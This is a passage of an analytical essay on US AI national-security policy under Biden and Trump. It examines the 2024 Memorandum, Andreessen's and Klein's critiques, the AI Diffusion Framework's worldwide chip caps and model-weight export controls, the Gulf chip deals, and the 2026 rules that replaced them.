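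Officials expected these limits to speed adoption, because staff who do not know what the law allows tend to avoid new tools. Sullivan compared the limits to early railway safety standards, which let trains run faster. The argument is plausible for ordinary office and intelligence work, but it has little bearing on the nuclear rule, which is meant to prohibit a use however efficient it might be.

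The Memorandum's third objective was international, and in this area the administration talked to its main rival, China. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI risk, and experts from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan called the meeting a "candid and constructive initial conversation", but he also accused China of using AI for repression and disinformation.

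In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Negotiated limits between rivals are one mark of weapons policy, but this agreement left both countries free to train whatever AI models they liked. It was a political statement with no inspections, and it concerned AI's role in the command of nuclear forces.

### Andreessen's account

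The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says officials had something far more drastic in mind. He met members of the administration in May 2024 and called the meetings "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials expected "two or three companies" to remain, under government control, and had advised him not to bother with start-ups. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him saying the meeting led him to endorse Trump.

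In December 2024 he gave a similar account to Bari Weiss in a Free Press interview. He said officials had told him that the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. If that had been the policy, the comparison with the Atomic Energy Act would be nearly exact.

TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed this account. He had been in meetings with officials and other AI companies and had heard no such plan. Altman was not neutral, since OpenAI would probably have been one of the few favoured companies. Buchanan described the policy in almost opposite terms when Ezra Klein interviewed him for the New York Times in March 2025. Klein summed up Buchanan's position as being that the administration had done very little to hold AI back, that everything was voluntary, and that it had asked only for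 safety data. This summary slightly understates the policy, because the 2023 order made the reports compulsory.

The published documents do not support Andreessen's version. The Memorandum called for a competitive AI market and purchasing rules that newcomers could manage. It also told defence and intelligence officials to keep in regular touch with American investors. The reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations was far above what an ordinary start-up could afford.

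We cannot tell from these documents what someone said in a private meeting five months earlier. An official may well have speculated about classifying AI research, or predicted that only a few companies could afford frontier training. But Andreessen described a settled plan, and the administration took no step towards it in its remaining eight months. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, revived the story in March 2026. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media-watchdog site, reported his complaint that the officials responsible had since gone to work for Anthropic, but their later jobs are not evidence of what they planned in 2024.

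### Klein's objection that policy was too modest

Klein's complaint was the opposite of Andreessen's. He told Buchanan that officials would tell him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but when he asked what to do about it, "things get a little hazy". Apart from the chip controls, he could not see what the policy debate was about.

Buchanan answered that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He thought it was consistent to expect very powerful AI soon and still not have a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. The chip controls were meant to gain time, and the AI Safety Institute would give the next administration something to build on when it had to decide how much to regulate.

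This is a good defence of not writing detailed rules in 2024, but it is less convincing about the institutions. Sullivan had said that policy must be ready for the whole range of forecasts, including very rapid progress. Under rapid progress, a testing body that depends on the companies' consent may find a danger and be unable to act on it. The administration could have asked Congress for a power to delay a dangerous release and left the details for later, though Congress might have refused. As it was, the next president could undo the whole arrangement without Congress.

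### What remains in late 2026

Trump rescinded the 2024 Memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), so no part of it remains in force. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses the 2024 Memorandum of burdening the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates" and of leaving the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Several of its policies nevertheless survive in NSPM-11 or in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days earlier.

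| Biden's Memorandum, 2024 | Trump's directives, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faster government adoption of frontier models | Same aim, with several suppliers for each need |
| Help for AI companies against spies and hackers | Same aim, through voluntary partnerships |
| Voluntary tests by a civilian institute before release | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days, with a focus on cyber capabilities |
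| Priority for skilled immigration | Nothing comparable |
| International rules for AI | A strategy for sharing findings on foreign AI threats with allies |
| Companion framework with a list of prohibited uses | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change, especially in keeping human commanders responsible for what AI does. Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, emphasises in the same piece that testing has moved from a civilian standards body to the security agencies. The civil-liberties group EPIC is more critical in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), where it regards the new directive's promises on constitutional rights as lip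 service. Horowitz is right about the general direction, but the loss of the prohibited-uses list matters because a specific ban is easier to enforce than a general promise to obey the law.

Trump's officials have also claimed more control over AI companies than Biden's did. Under the new directive, agencies must ensure that no supplier can, without government approval, disable or materially alter an AI system the armed forces rely on. They must also generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" after the administration's relatively hands-off start. Pre-release review remains voluntary under the executive order, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced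 cyber capabilities. Biden's officials never required an American developer to do this.

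## The case that policy went too far: worldwide licensing under the AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended chip licensing to the whole world. Earlier rules had targeted China and a few dozen countries that might pass chips on to it. The framework also formally covered allies such as Germany and Japan. This is stronger evidence than anything in the China controls that the administration treated the technology like a weapon.

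### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to buyers in any country, although exceptions meant that not every exporter had to apply. It kept the 2023 threshold of 4,800 TPP, with a lower one for very dense chips, and again used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made abroad.

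Eighteen allies kept nearly unrestricted access to advanced AI chips: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A buyer there needed no licence if it certified that it would not pass the chips on or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. The buyer's parent company also had to be based in one of these countries or the United States, so the German subsidiary of an Indian firm did not qualify.

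The framework kept the existing presumption of denial for China, Russia, Iran and the other countries under American arms embargoes. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists 22 such countries, plus Macau.

All other countries faced a cap. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts their number at about 120, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for a country reached 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse further licences. The cap could double for a country whose government promised to protect the chips.

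### What the caps meant in chips

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,824, the same as the H200, so a cap of 790 million TPP is equivalent to about 49,900 H100s. Elon Musk's company xAI put about twice that many into a single data centre in Memphis in 2024.

Small orders did not count towards the cap. Any buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, if it bought directly from the exporter and not through a distributor. Thirty buyers in one country, each importing the maximum, could bring in more in a year than the country's cap allowed over three years. BIS evidently cared more about large clusters under one owner than about the total number of chips in a country.

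| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

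A country that put its entire ordinary allowance of 49,900 H100s into one cluster could still have trained a very large model. At 40 percent of their top speed, the chips would perform 10²⁶ calculations in about two months. That was roughly the amount of computation used to train frontier models when BIS wrote the rule, but BIS expected developers to need far larger clusters by 2027.

### Approved operators

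A company could avoid the country cap by becoming an approved operator, which the Bureau of Industry and Security called a "validated end user". The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the company's chips then counted against its own allowance.

Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in those 19 countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore install up to 250,000 outside the 19 countries, including up to 70,000 in India, and had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

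Companies from capped countries could apply for approval one country at a time if their government had reached an arrangement with Washington. Their chip allowances grew every quarter until 2027, and BIS set them to allow clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. By 2027 one approved company could have had more than six times as many chips as the ordinary cap allowed its whole country, which gave large buyers a strong reason to accept the conditions.

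Those conditions look much more like requirements for a defence contractor than for an ordinary buyer of computer equipment. Operators had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm and a 15-minute response. Operators had to account for their chips twice a year and deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military. They could not train a frontier model outside the 19 countries without permission.

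### A licence for the model itself

The Framework's restriction on exporting model weights was the administration's most direct control on AI itself. It applied only to unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting requirement. BIS would by default refuse a licence to send such weights to a company from outside the 19 countries. American and allied companies could store them in a capped country without a licence if the site met the main security conditions.

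BIS gave two reasons for this strictness. Someone who stole the weights could remove a model's safeguards and keep its abilities permanently, and could also copy the weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly. BIS used training compute to decide which models were dangerous because it is easy to measure and generally rises with performance, though it said it would consider better measures. The control also covered foreign developers, so a company in Bangalore that trained a model of this size on chips subject to American law needed an American licence to export the weights.

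BIS exempted models whose developers published the weights. It knew of no open model above the threshold, judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and thought their benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks for now. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since no one would have reason to steal it. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved, even if the improvements came from China.

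An American developer needed a licence to send its best model to a customer in Delhi, but the exemption let it publish the same weights for everyone, including the Chinese army. Export law generally leaves published information alone, and restricting publication would raise free-speech problems. Still, the Atomic Energy Act did not let companies avoid secrecy rules by publishing a bomb design. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, host Sebastian Mallaby complained that neither Biden nor Trump had got serious about limiting open models, which no one can withdraw after release. McGuire agreed that this was a problem and admitted he had no good answer.

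BIS also did not restrict the use of models. Customers in capped countries could still send questions to an American model over the internet, because the weights stayed on the developer's servers. A Chinese researcher employed by an American laboratory did not need a licence to work with the weights either. BIS was trying to control where the weights were, while letting companies sell what the models produced.

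### Non-proliferation without a treaty

BIS described its aim as "controlling the proliferation of advanced AI models", and the scheme resembles nuclear policy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that gave up nuclear weapons could receive civilian nuclear technology if they accepted international inspections. Mallaby suggested a similar bargain for AI, in which countries would get access if they agreed not to release dangerous models openly. He had in mind a future deal between Washington and Beijing, but the Diffusion Framework already contained part of the bargain, because it sorted countries by trust and offered more chips in return for safeguards.

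The comparison fails in other respects. Reactors are few and large, and inspectors can measure the uranium going in and the spent fuel coming out. Nvidia sells chips by the million to private companies, and it is much harder to check how they use them. The treaty also commits the nuclear powers, at least on paper, to pursue disarmament. Washington promised no restraint of its own and consulted hardly any of the countries subject to its caps before it issued the rule.

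Mallaby's main objection was that the administration had focused on the wrong danger. He argued that by trying to hold China back, it lost the partner it needed to keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire answered that officials had considered managing AI jointly with China and judged it much riskier than staying ahead. He said Beijing regards arms control as something Washington used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

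But he also recalled that the two superpowers had quietly cooperated on devices that stop an unauthorised person from arming a warhead. He thought limited agreements with China were possible during fierce competition, which seems right. The Framework did not rule out such agreements, but it did nothing to advance them.

### What companies and allies objected to

Nvidia's vice-president Ned Finkle called the rule a regulatory morass of more than 200 pages, drafted in secret. He argued that America had won its lead through open competition, and that Washington was now trying to rig the market, which would weaken that lead without improving security. His complaint that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers was weak, because an exception let companies export gaming chips without a licence to any country not under an arms embargo.

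Oracle had a stronger case as a cloud company. Its executive Ken Glueck attacked the draft before publication, arguing that BIS was about to regulate the worldwide cloud business over a danger found in only a small part of it. Most customers rent computing power for uses such as fraud detection or medical imaging. He estimated that the rule would shrink the global chip market open to American firms by 80 percent and hand the rest to Chinese competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that officials had rushed out a huge change days before a new president took over, without meaningful industry input.

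Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 allies. The European Commission objected that the whole Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Union is also a single market, so a company with data centres in Germany and Poland would have faced different rules in each country. The Polish government protested too. Poland is a NATO ally that buys American tanks and fighter aircraft, and it could reasonably ask why Washington trusted it with those but limited its purchases of computer chips.

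*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, predicted a "compliance nightmare" because BIS had set one cap for every country, "be it India or the Solomon Islands". The uniform cap is hard to defend because it would probably never have affected most small countries, while India, with 1.4 billion people, would have had to depend on approved operators for any large expansion.

Microsoft said in February 2025 that customers in capped countries had begun to worry about whether they could get enough American chips in future, which might lead them to turn to China. This was probably the best commercial argument against the framework. A data centre is a commitment for many years, so a cap can deter a buyer who is still well below it.

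### The defenders' answer

The main argument for worldwide licensing is the risk of diversion. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary. When officials add one such country to the list, the buyer can move to another. A worldwide requirement closes this route and also lets officials see where the large clusters are.

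The caps were also meant to keep most frontier training in the United States and allied countries. Sullivan defended this aim on The Cognitive Revolution podcast in 2025, though he wanted the world to run on American chips and supported data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia if they met high security standards. He wanted to limit the number of chips because he thought America, which had long depended on the Middle East for oil, should not come to depend on it for compute. He was firm that the most advanced training runs should not take place in the Gulf.

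McGuire's figures weaken the claim that the caps would have handed the market to China, at least in the short run. He estimated that even on generous assumptions, Huawei would produce only about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's, and by Huawei's own plans the gap would grow to seventeen times within two years. American companies were also short of chips, so Nvidia could probably have sold them much of what a cap kept it from exporting. McGuire is defending his own policy, but Huawei's lack of chips is a serious problem for the critics' argument. Their argument is stronger over ten years, when Huawei may have more to sell.

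### Rescission and the Gulf deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. BIS said the Framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

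Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day. Later that week American and Emirati officials announced plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. Even if these had been only H100s, one year's imports would have been ten times the ordinary three-year cap for a country.

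In *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, explained the thinking behind such deals to Thompson. He said Biden's officials had a "Manhattan Project kind of vibe" because they saw a race to build one enormous model that would change everything. Trump's officials wanted companies around the world to build on American chips and the accompanying Nvidia software. Ball added that people sometimes exaggerate how much Biden regulated.

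The first large approvals were more cautious than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. Because a GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, either order would have exceeded the Framework's ordinary country cap, though it would have fitted within the allowance for an approved operator by mid-2026. Trump's officials had rejected the Framework's published formula but kept much of its method, negotiating the numbers with each buyer.

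### The replacement of November 2026

The Framework remained in the regulations for another year. In the spring of 2026 McGuire said it was "still technically on the books", though nobody enforced it and nothing had replaced it. He pointed out that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud.

The delay may have caused a more basic problem by leaving exporters unsure which licence requirements still applied. The Framework had merged the earlier requirement for particular countries into a worldwide one, which BIS then stopped enforcing. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported an 18-month gap that might have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newest chips without licences. Trump officials denied there had been a gap. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sales to any company with a Chinese parent needed a licence, wherever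 the buyer was.

The Framework is no longer in force in any form. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, reports that BIS has formally repealed it. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main changes:

- It restores the earlier licence requirements for China and the other countries they covered.
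- It adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned buyers there if the exporter reports the sale.
- It requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests the White House did not see it as a technical matter for BIS alone.

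The Framework's defenders were right about diversion. The administration that had denounced worldwide licensing concluded eighteen months later that Chinese companies were getting computing power through third countries, and it extended its controls to five more of those countries. But it did so without requiring licences for Germany or capping exports to Poland, which supports the allies' complaint that the Framework was broader than necessary.

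Nobody can say from experience whether caps or open sales better protect American leadership, because the caps never took effect. The Gulf approvals show that Washington can allow large chip sales under security conditions, but not whether the buyers will keep buying American technology once China can offer a good alternative. Sullivan's worry about dependence is also untested. It would become serious if American companies moved their largest training runs to Abu Dhabi for its cheap power. The new rule's exemption for American-owned buyers suggests that Trump's officials worry more about who controls the chips than about where they are.
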